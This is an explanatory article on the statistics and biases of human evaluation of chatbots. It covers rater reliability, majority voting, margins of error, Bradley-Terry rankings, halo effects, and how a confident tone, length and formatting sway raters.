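Two people who rate the same reply often disagree, yet a chatbot's overall score can be nearly the same each time a team repeats the evaluation. Ji and colleagues expect any one rating to contain a lot of random error. Some ratings are too high and others too low, so averaging hundreds of them cancels most of the error.

### How averaging reduces noise

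Suppose a single rating has a reliability of r, so that a share r of the variance comes from real differences between replies and the rest is noise. If k people rate each reply and make independent errors, averaging keeps the real differences and divides the noise variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910.

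For yes-or-no labels on many replies, Krippendorff's alpha is close to the reliability of one rater. In the static tests of Meena, alpha was 0.42 for sensibleness and 0.30 for specificity. With five raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 5 × 0.42 / (1 + 4 × 0.42) = 0.78 for sensibleness and 5 × 0.30 / (1 + 4 × 0.30) = 0.68 for specificity.

| Raters per reply | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
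|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Specificity | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |

Each extra rater adds less reliability than the one before. Going from five raters to ten doubles the cost and raises reliability by only 0.10 to 0.13. Averaging also can't remove an error that all raters share. If everyone overrates long replies, the formula counts that preference as a real difference between replies.

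Averaging over more material also increases agreement between raters. In a study of machine translation, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in 15 sets of English-German translations and 13 sets of English-Chinese ones. When two raters ranked the sets on a single document, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents both had rated, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.85.

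### What a majority vote does to the percentages

Many teams take a majority vote on each reply instead of averaging the labels. If each of five raters says yes with probability p, the chance of at least three yes votes is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

For p = 0.6, this is 0.08 + 0.26 + 0.35, or about 68%.

| Chance that one rater says yes | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
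| Chance that the majority says yes | 1% | 16% | 50% | 68% | 84% | 99% |

Voting pushes percentages away from 50%. This is useful if yes is the right answer and the people who say no have made a mistake. If people simply have different opinions, voting exaggerates how much they agree.

Taking the majority vote of several raters can change which chatbot scores higher. Suppose five raters judge each reply. Each rater independently has a 60% chance of saying yes to any reply from Chatbot A, while all five say yes to the same 65% of Chatbot B's replies and no to the rest. Chatbot B leads by 65% to 60% on individual labels, but Chatbot A leads by 68% to 65% on majority votes.

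The published figures for XiaoIce show a small effect of this kind. Its specificity was 17% by majority vote, but the agreement figures imply that about 20% of the individual labels were "specific". Voting may also have raised the human sensibleness score of 97% that Meena was compared with. In free conversation, each of Meena's replies got a label from one crowdworker, while each line written by a person got a majority vote of five. If each rater had a 90% chance of calling any human line sensible, people would score 90% with one label per line and 99% with a vote of five.

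### The margin of error

A score also depends on which conversation openings the team happened to use. If a share p of n independent replies gets a yes, the standard error of the percentage is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If 80% of a chatbot's replies to Meena's 1,477 openings make sense, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,477), or 1.04 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the score is 80%, give or take 2 points.

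The margin for a difference between two chatbots is wider, at almost 3 points if their scores are independent, so a lead of 82% to 80% could be due to chance. But both chatbots reply to the same openings, and an opening that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A team can usually detect smaller differences by comparing the chatbots opening by opening.

### Labels that are not independent

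Replies from the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together because they share a topic and the same person may be typing odd remarks throughout. In interactive evaluation, the same crowdworker also labels all of them, so a harsh crowdworker lowers every label in the conversation. A second reply from the same conversation therefore adds less information than a reply from a new one.

If each conversation has m replies and the labels of two replies in it have a correlation of ρ, then n replies are worth only

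n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 100 conversations with seven chatbot replies each. With a correlation of 0.1, the 700 replies are worth about 438, and the standard error for a score of 80% rises from 1.5 to 1.9 points. With a correlation of 0.3, they are worth 250, and the standard error is 2.5 points.

DialoGPT's results may show this effect. Crowdworkers labeled 2,660 of its replies in 300 conversations, and Adiwardana and colleagues report its specificity as 39%, plus or minus 4 points. If the replies were independent, even a 95% margin would be just under 2 points. Differences between groups of workers could also explain the wider margin.

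A simple remedy is to average the labels within each conversation and calculate the standard error from those averages. Riley and colleagues did something similar for translations. To test whether two systems differed, they repeatedly swapped the systems' names at random and checked how often a gap as large as the real one appeared. They swapped the names for a whole document at once because the ratings of its sentences are not independent.

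Labels can also depend on each other because one person rates many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied how much this matters. They drew labels from real datasets to simulate two models, then randomly changed 30% of the second model's labels to make it worse. They calculated how many labels a significance test needed to detect the difference.

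One dataset contained social media comments that people had labeled for toxicity in batches of 20. The researchers needed 2,500 labels to find a difference in accuracy when they took the batches into account, but only 500 when they ignored them. The factor of five is rough because they tried only a few numbers of labels, and for some other measures the requirement only doubled. Still, a team that treats every label as independent will be too confident in its results.

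### What happened when teams repeated their evaluations

Repeating an evaluation also reveals errors that a formula leaves out. Across Meena's seven evaluations in each setup, SSA had a standard deviation of 2 points on the fixed openings and 1 point in free conversation.

The standard deviation for the fixed openings is higher than independent errors should produce, which is about 1 point at most because the openings were the same each time. Something may have shifted whole evaluations up or down, such as a different group of crowdworkers, and shifts of about 1.7 points would explain the difference. But seven runs give only a rough estimate, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.4 points.

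The results also don't show that free conversation gives steadier scores. If the two methods were equally stable, one standard deviation would still be at least twice the other about 12% of the time.

Scores in these runs had a standard deviation of 1 point, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The full version of Meena's 7-point lead over the base version is far too large to be chance. The 2-point gain from changing how Meena samples words is much less certain.

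Collecting more labels doesn't correct an error that the whole group of raters shares. If Monday's crowdworkers score everything 3 points too low, 10,000 labels from them will give a very precise score that is still 3 points too low. Smith and colleagues saw their ratings of single chatbots drift from day to day, so they ran all four chatbots at the same time. If the raters are harsh one day, every score drops, but the differences between chatbots stay roughly the same. They collected pairwise comparisons over several days in different weeks, which averaged out some of the variation.

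Riley and colleagues applied the same idea to individual raters. They simulated repeated studies and checked how often a second study preserved the order of every pair of systems that had differed significantly in the first. If the same person rates all systems' translations of a text, a harsh rater affects all the systems equally. For English-German, assigning raters this way roughly doubled the chance that the second study preserved the order, compared with assigning translations without such a rule.

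The overall scores from Ji and colleagues' two runs with free topics correlated at 0.97, and the scores from their run with set topics correlated with those from the first run at 0.98. Even with correlations this high, chatbots with close scores can change rank. When the topics were set, the chatbots in second and third place swapped positions, and the one in eighth place fell to last.

The ten chatbots were five models, each with and without an invented personality. Their overall scores, measured in standard deviations of a worker's ratings, ranged from 0.53 to −0.24. A correlation of 0.97 implies a random error of about 0.05 in each score. An error of that size hardly affects a comparison of the best chatbot with the worst, but the three lowest scores were only 0.04 apart. About 8 of the 45 pairs of chatbots had a statistically significant difference in one of the two runs with free topics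 but not in the other.

### More raters or more replies

A team with a fixed budget has to choose between more raters per reply and more replies. For an average score, the standard error with N replies and K raters per reply is

√(p(1 − p) × (r/N + (1 − r)/(NK)))

where p is the share of yes labels and r is again the reliability of one rating. Extra raters reduce only the second term, while extra replies reduce both. The table uses p = 0.8 and r = 0.42.

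| Openings | Raters per reply | Labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,477 | 1 | 1,477 | 1.04 points |
| 1,477 | 5 | 7,385 | 0.76 points |
| 7,385 | 1 | 7,385 | 0.47 points |

Riley and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where rankings were consistently more stable with one rating per document than with two ratings for each of half as many documents. They recommend one rating per item for ranking systems, but caution that their raters were experts and that other tasks may differ. A chatbot team still needs several labels for at least some replies to measure agreement, and these labels also make careless raters easier to find. New openings take work to write, so collecting more labels for existing replies can also be easier than adding new conversations.

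Some researchers recommend far more raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated ways to divide a labeling budget between items and raters. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough to reliably tell two models apart on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports that as many as 100 ratings per item can give more repeatable results than fewer ratings on more items.

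The two kinds of advice serve different purposes. Riley and colleagues wanted to rank systems by the quality of their output. The simulations compare models that, like LLM judges, produce labels meant to match people's. Suppose 60% of people call a reply safe and 40% call it unsafe. One judge, asked repeatedly, answers "safe" 60% of the time, and another always answers "safe". Both give the majority's answer most often, but only the first reflects the range of opinion. To tell which judge does so, a team needs enough raters to know that people are split 60 to 40.

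Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that three to five raters are often too few, but that adding items helps more than adding raters if the goal is to match the majority.

The figure of 1,000 labels also depends on how different the models are. In the 2026 study that tracked raters across items, Pandita and colleagues found that 5,000 labels were enough to detect a difference in accuracy on one dataset when they changed 30% of the second model's labels. When they changed only 20%, even 50,000 labels were not enough.

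### From pairwise choices to a ranking

Pairwise comparisons produce win rates for pairs of chatbots, and a team needs a way to turn these into one ranking. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, published by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952 and now also used by public voting sites. It gives each chatbot a positive number, its strength s, so that

probability that A beats B = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

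If A has a strength of 2 and B has a strength of 1, A should win two-thirds of their comparisons. This expected share depends only on the ratio of their strengths, so doubling every strength doesn't change it.

Suppose raters make 100 comparisons for each pair of three chatbots. A beats B 60 times, B beats C 70 times, and A beats C 65 times. A therefore has 125 wins in total, B has 110 and C has 65. The standard fitting method looks for strengths that predict exactly these totals. It starts by giving every chatbot a strength of 1, then repeatedly replaces each strength with

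total wins / sum over opponents of (comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength))

In the first round, A's new strength is 125 / (100/2 + 100/2) = 1.25. B gets 1.10 and C gets 0.65. The next round uses these values, and the rounds continue until the values stop changing. If C's final strength is set to 1, B's is 1.87 and A's is 2.31.

| Comparison | Actual wins for the first chatbot | Predicted by the model |
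|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 55 |
| B against C | 70 | 65 |
| A against C | 65 | 70 |

The model gets the totals right but is off by 5 wins on each pair. One number per chatbot can't reproduce all three results, because if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by a wider margin than it did. The errors could be due to chance, or C may have a quality that especially appeals to raters when they see it next to A.

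The model doesn't require every pair of chatbots to be compared. If A and C had never been compared, the model would multiply A's odds against B (60 to 40) by B's odds against C (70 to 30) and predict that A beats C 78% of the time. In this example the actual figure was 65%, so such predictions need checking.

The model also cannot represent circular preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, all three get the same strength. The ranking then shows a three-way tie, although raters favored one chatbot in every pair.

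### What a majority label hides

Aroyo and Welty argue in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) that reducing raters' votes to a single answer discards useful information, because raters often disagree when the example is unclear.

They had crowdworkers read sentences from medical texts and choose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as a drug and a disease. One sentence described antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, and everyone chose "treats". Another was about people using DDT against the insects that spread typhus during the Second World War, because antibiotics were scarce. Workers disagreed on this one. A reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't state it.

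Aroyo and Welty therefore keep the count of votes for each answer. For one example sentence, all 13 votes went to the same relation. For another, four went to "causes", three to "associated with" and four to "other". A program makes a less serious mistake by giving an unusual answer for the second sentence than by getting the first one wrong, and a test can give that mistake less weight.

The counts can also show that the answer options are poor. In one experiment workers chose "other" most often, which suggested that the list of relations didn't suit the sentences. When a problem like this causes disagreement, stricter guidelines may only hide the disagreement, because workers have to choose answers they don't believe.

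Aroyo and Welty find careless workers by looking for people who regularly disagree with the group and don't generally agree with any other worker. They first set aside the least clear sentences, so that nobody looks unreliable because they were given a difficult batch.

Their evidence supports the claim that disagreement can identify unclear examples, but not their broader claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative. LaMDA's draft reply that Rosalie Gascoigne inspired Miró was wrong, no matter how many raters would have accepted it.

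Disagreement about safety is harder to attribute to unclear wording. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 raters in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving the same label throughout. Of the overall ratings from the remaining 104, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

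The crowd's majority label differed from a safety expert's label for 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd chose "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The experts were in-house staff who write the rating guidelines, so their labels reflect company policy rather than a neutral standard. The majority rule may partly explain why the crowd chose "safe" more often, since it labels a conversation safe even if 40% of raters rate it unsafe.

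Adding raters makes a minority's objections even less likely to affect the label. If a third of people consider a conversation unsafe, the chance that a majority of random raters will call it unsafe falls from 26% with three raters to 21% with five and almost zero with 104.

The disagreement in DICES is harder to interpret. Aroyo and colleagues compared agreement within racial and ethnic groups, and which group agreed most depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by a reliability coefficient, and white raters by the share who chose the most popular answer. The researchers acknowledge that they can't yet fully separate sincere differences of belief from mistakes and poorly designed questions.

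*Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) also argues that majority votes force a consensus and hide ambiguity. It adds that small groups of raters miss part of the range of opinion. Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data labeling from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that the field still wrongly treats disagreement as technical noise.

### The case for a single label

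Developers often have to make a yes-or-no decision. A safety filter either blocks a reply or lets it through, and knowing that 38% of people object doesn't settle which. To turn the ratings into a single label, the team has to choose a rule. It doesn't have to be a simple majority; the team could block any reply that at least a quarter of raters object to.

With few raters, the split is also a poor guide to what people in general think. A vote of three to two in favor of yes happens 35% of the time when 60% of people would say yes, and 20% of the time when 80% would. Someone who sees that vote on a single reply can't tell whether the public is divided or the sample was unrepresentative. Combining votes across many replies gives a much better estimate of general opinion.

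To get a chatbot's overall score, a team may only need to average all the individual labels, without a majority label or a detailed record of opinion for each reply. The average is as easy to calculate as a score based on majority labels, and it counts a narrow vote differently from a unanimous one.

The strongest reason to keep individual votes is that a team can turn them into single labels later but can't recover them from the labels. An anonymous code for each rater is useful too, because it lets others check whether a few raters had a large influence on the result. Pandita and colleagues needed such codes for their 2026 study and found that public datasets often leave them out.

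## What makes ratings go up or down

Even when a chatbot's score is stable, researchers may not know what the raters were responding to. They can investigate by comparing answers to different questions about the same replies, or by changing one feature of the replies and checking whether the ratings change.

### SSA and human-likeness

The main evidence for SSA is that it closely matches crowdworkers' separate judgments of whether replies seemed human-like. Adiwardana and colleagues report an R² of 0.96 between the two. Sensibleness and specificity each also correlated highly with these judgments.

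The comparison covered only a few systems, and they differed widely in quality, which makes a high R² easier to reach. R² is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction errors to the variance of the scores being predicted. Suppose human-likeness scores predicted from SSA are typically off by 4 points. If the actual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, R² is 1 − 16/400 = 0.96. If the chatbots are more similar and the standard deviation is only 5 points, the same errors give an R² of 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that SSA can rank two good chatbots by how human they seem.

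It also used only the fixed openings, which left out XiaoIce. A chatbot designed for empathy might have been the most informative case.

Crowdworkers gave both sets of labels after reading the same kind of material in the same setup, so any habit they shared would have raised or lowered both scores together. The two judgments are also close in meaning, since a reply that makes no sense is usually one a person would not give.

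Newer systems can make sense without seeming human. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a Turing test on nine spoken dialogue systems. In an online game, 397 participants listened to short recordings and judged whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. They took the systems for people 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese. When crowdworkers rated 18 features of the dialogues, the systems scored close to people on logical coherence and on remembering what the other speaker had said, but much worse on rhythm, emphasis and hesitations such as "um".

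The artificial voices explain only part of this. The researchers also had speech synthesizers read out scripts, some of them adapted from conversations between people, and participants judged these recordings to be human more often than they did most of the nine systems. The gap may be smaller for text chatbots, which have no voice that could sound artificial.

### Engaging but not human-like

*What makes a good conversation?* (2019) showed early on that two measures of overall quality can disagree. The researchers built 28 versions of a small neural chatbot. More than 100 crowdworkers chatted with each version for six turns and then answered eight questions, most of them on a scale from 1 to 4. Other crowdworkers talked to each other and answered the same questions. The table gives average scores, adjusted for harsh and lenient raters.

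| | Engagingness | Humanness | Making sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.04 | 3.35 | 3.68 |
| Most engaging version | 2.99 | 2.35 | 3.47 |
| Version with less repetition | 2.82 | 2.40 | 3.58 |
| Basic version | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.35 |

The most engaging version nearly matched people on engagingness but scored a full point lower on humanness. A team that asked only about engagingness could have reported that its chatbot had reached human level.

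The near tie may be partly due to the task. Everyone was getting to know a stranger while playing a character from a short profile, and even conversations between people averaged only 3.04. The researchers suspected that some workers rated the task instead of the chatbot when asked about interestingness. A version of the chatbot that used rarer words scored 2.93 for interestingness, only slightly higher than the 2.84 it scored without this change. But when crowdworkers saw conversations from the two versions side by side, they chose the one with rarer words as more interesting 84% of the time.

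The researchers changed the chatbot's habits deliberately, so their results are better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. Reducing repetition raised engagingness from 2.29 to 2.82, the largest gain in the study. Engagingness peaked when about 66% of replies contained a question, compared with 29% of the lines in the human conversations used as a reference. When almost every reply contained a question, it fell from 2.99 to 2.74, although only 12% of workers said the chatbot asked too many. That version also repeated itself more, which may explain part of the drop.

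### The halo effect

The halo effect is an overall impression that colors the answers to every separate question. Müller and colleagues looked for it in their onlookers' ratings of movie recommendation dialogues. They averaged the ratings of each dialogue on each of the 18 qualities, calculated how strongly every pair of qualities correlated, and grouped the qualities that rose and fell together. Thirteen of the 18 fell into three groups:

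- satisfaction, trust, and the intentions to use the system and to buy something
- user control, adaptability and attentiveness
- accuracy, response quality, understanding, ease of use, usefulness and transparency

The groups were also related to one another, and Müller and colleagues conclude that these ratings mostly reflect one general impression of quality. The other five qualities were more independent: humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability, and whether the interaction was adequate.

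Correlations alone can't prove a halo effect. A recommender that understands a request will usually suggest better movies, and better suggestions should leave the person more satisfied, so careful raters would also produce correlated scores. Some of the qualities that look independent may do so only because their ratings were noisy. If the errors on two questions are unrelated, the expected correlation between their average ratings can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. This limit is 0.69 for satisfaction and accuracy, which both have a reliability of 0.69, and √(0.69 × 0.41) = 0.53 for satisfaction and humanness. Noise doesn't explain every case, because novelty and user control had the same reliability, 0.59, but only user control was grouped with other qualities.

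A cleaner test would compare one group of workers' accuracy ratings with another group's satisfaction ratings. If the correlation dropped sharply, individual workers' impressions would be the cause.

An experiment in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides stronger evidence. Prolific workers checked replies from language models for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements. For some requests, the researchers showed a reply that the same model had written to a different request. Workers correctly marked these replies as irrelevant, but they also marked more of them as factually wrong and self-contradictory. Neither fault depends on the request, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of what the request said. Seeing one obvious flaw apparently made workers more willing to assume others.

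The mismatch did not make workers report repetition or refusal more often. Workers can easily see whether a reply refuses to answer, but checking its facts takes effort. The halo effect may therefore be strongest on questions that take effort to answer properly.

Earlier questions can also affect the overall score. Some of the workers checked each reply for errors before giving it an overall score, and others gave only an overall score. In almost every case, the errors correlated more strongly with the scores from workers who had just looked for them. Asking about repetition before asking for an overall rating will probably make repetition count for more in that rating.

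### When different questions get the same answer

In the study by Smith and colleagues, raters chose between a reply from the standard BlenderBot and a reply from one of three related chatbots. The table gives the percentage of all choices that the standard BlenderBot won. The question raters were asked made little difference to this percentage.

| Question about the reply | No minimum length | Smaller model | No dialogue training |
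|---|---|---|---|
| Which would you prefer? | 63 | 48 | 80 |
| Which sounds more human? | 63 | 51 | 81 |
| Which is more interesting? | 68 | 49 | 71 |

Each worker answered the same question throughout a conversation, so answers to different questions could not influence one another as they can in a long questionnaire. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether workers read all three questions as "Which is better?" or the better chatbot really was better in all three ways.

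Workers who saw the three questions together did distinguish between some of them. Without the minimum length, the share of replies they found interesting fell from 44% to 35%, while the share they liked stayed at about 70%. Longer replies therefore seemed more interesting but were not better liked. But the percentages for liking a reply and finding it human-like were within 4 points of each other for all four chatbots, so asking both questions added little.

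### Later replies may count for more

In the same study, workers' ticks for later replies predicted their final rating better than ticks for earlier ones. This may be a recency effect, in which people give more weight to what happened last. Smith and colleagues estimated a weight for each of a chatbot's six replies:

final rating = a + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₆t₆

where t is the average of the ticks for a reply across the three questions, and b is the weight of that reply. In psychology experiments, recency effects are strongest when people give their judgment immediately, as these workers did.

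Besides poor memory, another possible cause is that later replies reveal more about a chatbot. The first replies were mostly greetings, and contradictions and repetition take time to appear. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by putting the same bad reply early in some conversations and late in others.

### What people who held the conversations valued

Finch and colleagues tested which behaviors on their checklist predicted the ratings given by the students who had talked to the chatbots. Crowdworkers had labeled the behaviors, so the relationship between behaviors and ratings could not have come from one person's general impression influencing both.

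Chatbots earned higher ratings when they understood emotions, stayed on the subject, and didn't contradict or repeat themselves. Violations of common sense were among the strongest predictors of lower ratings. Factual knowledge predicted little, whether the researchers measured it by correct facts, factual errors or ratings of informativeness. For example, asking how a dead pet is feeling would probably lower a chatbot's ratings more than giving the wrong date for a battle.

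The researchers also tested whether each behavior improved the prediction when the model already included the others. Most of the strong predictors did, including empathy, misread emotions, self-contradiction, repetition and common-sense errors, so they were not all measuring the same thing. When people rated whole conversations on separate qualities, their ratings overlapped much more, as you would expect from a halo effect.

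People may care more about facts than these results suggest. The students were chatting about whatever they liked and had no particular need for information, whereas someone looking up the dose of a medicine would care more about accuracy. One of the four chatbots got facts wrong in fewer than 1% of its replies, and a fault that rare can't explain much of the variation in ratings. Students may also have missed errors.

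Hosking and colleagues found a similar pattern for summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered a reply's overall score the most. Making factual errors or misrepresenting information from the request had much smaller effects. Here too, one group of workers gave the overall scores and another looked for errors. Hosking and colleagues then investigated how many factual errors workers were missing.

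### Confident tone and unnoticed errors

In a second experiment, the researchers gave language models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers checked the replies for errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The table gives the percentage of replies marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
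|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers judged the authoritative replies to be the most accurate, while the researchers judged them the least accurate. The crowdworkers reported errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious replies, but at less than a tenth of that rate in authoritative ones.

The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay suggests that few did so thoroughly. They earned £0.60 for checking two replies, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so they typically spent less than three minutes on each pair. The workers were attentive by the usual standards. In the earlier experiment with mismatched replies, workers rated the mismatched reply lower over 97% of the time. This kind of check shows that people are reading, but not that they can spot a false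 claim.

The researchers' own percentages are rough because they checked 300 replies across five sets of instructions, or about 60 per set before leaving out refusals. They also don't describe their labels as strictly unbiased. The difference between their 12.5% and 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between the researchers and the crowdworkers on authoritative replies is too large to be.

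Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Better replies may sound more confident, so this figure may overstate how much a confident tone raises scores. The cautious instruction also made the models refuse 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and refusals lower scores.

Recent studies suggest that people still have trouble noticing errors. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), participants rated the accuracy of chatbot answers about medicine, gardening and mathematics. Correct answers averaged 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62, a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

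*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examines how people use a chatbot's answers when searching for information, rather than how they rate them. When the chatbot's first answer was wrong, participants who trusted it more were less likely to reach the right answer. Each step up on the trust measure lowered the odds of success by about 31%. Participants who knew more about chatbots did better. Giving the chatbot a warm manner had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizable one.

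### Length and formatting

Hosking and colleagues found that workers preferred longer replies until the replies became too repetitive. Longer replies also tend to contain more information, so it is hard to tell how much of this preference is for length itself.

One approach is to use a very large number of votes and adjust for other differences. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* does this with about 128,000 votes that users cast on Arena in 2024 and 2025. A language model scored the accuracy of each reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers estimated how much accuracy, length and style each affected the choice. All the following figures are for an average user choosing between two replies that are otherwise the same:

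| Difference between the replies | Chance of choosing the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Length greater by one standard deviation | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| A table against no table | 54% |

Accuracy had the largest effect overall, but mainly because users rejected seriously wrong answers. A large difference in length mattered about as much as the difference between a perfect answer and one with some mistakes. Users may have missed those mistakes or not minded them. The accuracy scores are uncertain in the middle of the scale, where a second language model often gave a different score from the first.

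*Feedback Forensics* (2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits human votes reward, gives less favorable results for accuracy. On its scale, positive scores mean that Chatbot Arena votes favored a trait. Structured formatting scored 0.17, verbosity 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. Confident statements scored 0.10, while admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. These results can be consistent with the estimates in the table because two replies almost always differ in length but are often both accurate. Accuracy can therefore affect fewer votes, even if users care about it more.

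In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Arena. Their estimate of the effect of bold text depended heavily on what else they adjusted for. Without adjustment for other formatting, one standard deviation more bold text raised a reply's odds of winning by 27%. The figure fell to 19% when they adjusted for headers, lists, emoji and code blocks, and to 11% when they also adjusted for length and language. An 11% increase in the odds would turn an even contest into about 53 to 47.

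In that last analysis, length raised the odds by 8% overall, by 45% when the answers were short and by 6% when they were already long. Using a more varied vocabulary raised the odds by 17%, more than bold text did, though readers have to read an answer to notice its vocabulary and can see bold text before they start.

Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations, raising the odds by 16% when users voted after one message and by 3% when they voted after several. The effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Users may rely less on appearance once they know a chatbot better, but they chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

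### Errors and legitimate preferences

Whether an effect of tone, length or formatting on ratings is an error depends partly on the question. Any such effect is an error when raters are asked if a reply is factually correct, but when they are asked which reply they prefer, they can reasonably choose one because it has a table.

A preference can still rest on a mistake. Someone who picks a confident answer because they believe it is true would probably change their mind on learning that it was false, but someone who picks a chatbot because it repeats itself less or responds kindly to bad news has no such reason to. The recency effect is harder to classify because it distorts a score meant to describe the average reply, but may belong in a score meant to describe the impression a conversation leaves.

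People differ in their style preferences, which also suggests that some style effects are matters of taste. The Arena study estimates that 42% of users prefer replies without tables, although the average user slightly prefers replies with them. It also estimates that about 46% dislike emoji and only 9% prefer shorter replies. The researchers did not follow individual users across votes, so some of this variation may come from the same person wanting different things on different occasions.

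Preferences also depend on the task. Zilinskas and colleagues found that on Compar:IA, code blocks raised a reply's odds of winning by 13% for programming requests and lowered them by 6% for writing requests, which suggests that people don't simply favor formatting regardless of the task. They caution that they sorted requests by keywords and did not validate the method.

Length and bold text are the hardest cases, because a longer answer may be more complete and clear formatting may make it easier to use. Many rankings now offer style control, a statistical adjustment meant to remove the influence of length and formatting. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th on Compar:IA's public ranking.

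Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with seven tests of ability that don't depend on votes, and adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the agreement with all of them. For the broadest test, which covered 38 of the models, the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.70. If style control removed only bias, the agreement should have risen. None of the differences was statistically significant, so they don't show that the adjustment does harm, but they also don't support the idea that it reveals the more capable models. To settle the matter, researchers would have to vary how an answer is presented while keeping its content the same. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

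## Rated quality compared with what users want

A chatbot can score well on every question researchers ask raters and still be of little use to the person talking to it. How often that happens depends on how closely the questions match people's reasons for using a chatbot.

### What the questions leave out

SSA, the average of sensibleness and specificity, suits Adiwardana and colleagues' aim of measuring how human-like a conversation is, but most people use chatbots for other purposes. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) analyzed conversations up to July 2025 and found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of them.

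Meena's fixed openings are mostly small talk and include no arithmetic or deeper factual questions. The free conversations could cover any topic, but at 14 to 28 lines they may be too short to cover a subject in depth or to test whether the chatbot remembers something from much earlier.

The labels also don't cover empathy or long-term engagement, which XiaoIce's developers were aiming for, so we can't infer much from its SSA of 31% about whether people would keep using it. But the test provides no evidence that XiaoIce was good at its intended job either, and more than half of its replies made no sense.

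LaMDA's developers also measured interestingness, safety and groundedness, but they listed other qualities they had not measured. Thoppilan and colleagues note that a reply that is too formal or too casual can make people feel awkward even if it harms nobody, and that this matters far more in some cultures than in others.

Questions about what a chatbot does well can also miss what puts people off. *UXBench* (2026), a test of how people experience AI assistants, used Claude Opus 4.7 to describe the causes of satisfaction and dissatisfaction in each case, and people checked the resulting categories. Satisfaction came mostly from what the model could do, while dissatisfaction often came from how it dealt with the user. A developer could therefore make a chatbot more capable without removing the behavior that annoys people.

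### In role but not always helpful

LaMDA's role tests, in which the model played Mount Everest and a music recommender, show that two reasonable rating questions can give very different results. One group of crowdworkers talked to LaMDA and to the pretrained model, and three people from another group labeled each reply.

| | Helpful | Fits the role |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA as Mount Everest | 65% | 91% |
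| Pretrained model as Mount Everest | 18% | 85% |
| LaMDA as music recommender | 57% | 89% |
| Pretrained model as music recommender | 31% | 84% |

The chatbot stayed in role easily after a single greeting in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest. Being helpful was harder, because a reply had to be both useful and correct, and the crowdworkers checked facts and links with a search tool. When someone asked the pretrained model how tall it was, it stayed in role but didn't answer the question. It called itself the highest peak on Earth, refused to give its "vitals" and told the person they were probably unworthy of them.

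The tests produced 600 turns, so each of the four agents had at most about 150 replies if the turns were evenly divided. With so few replies, chance could explain the gaps of 5 or 6 points in role consistency, but not the gaps of 26 and 47 points in helpfulness.

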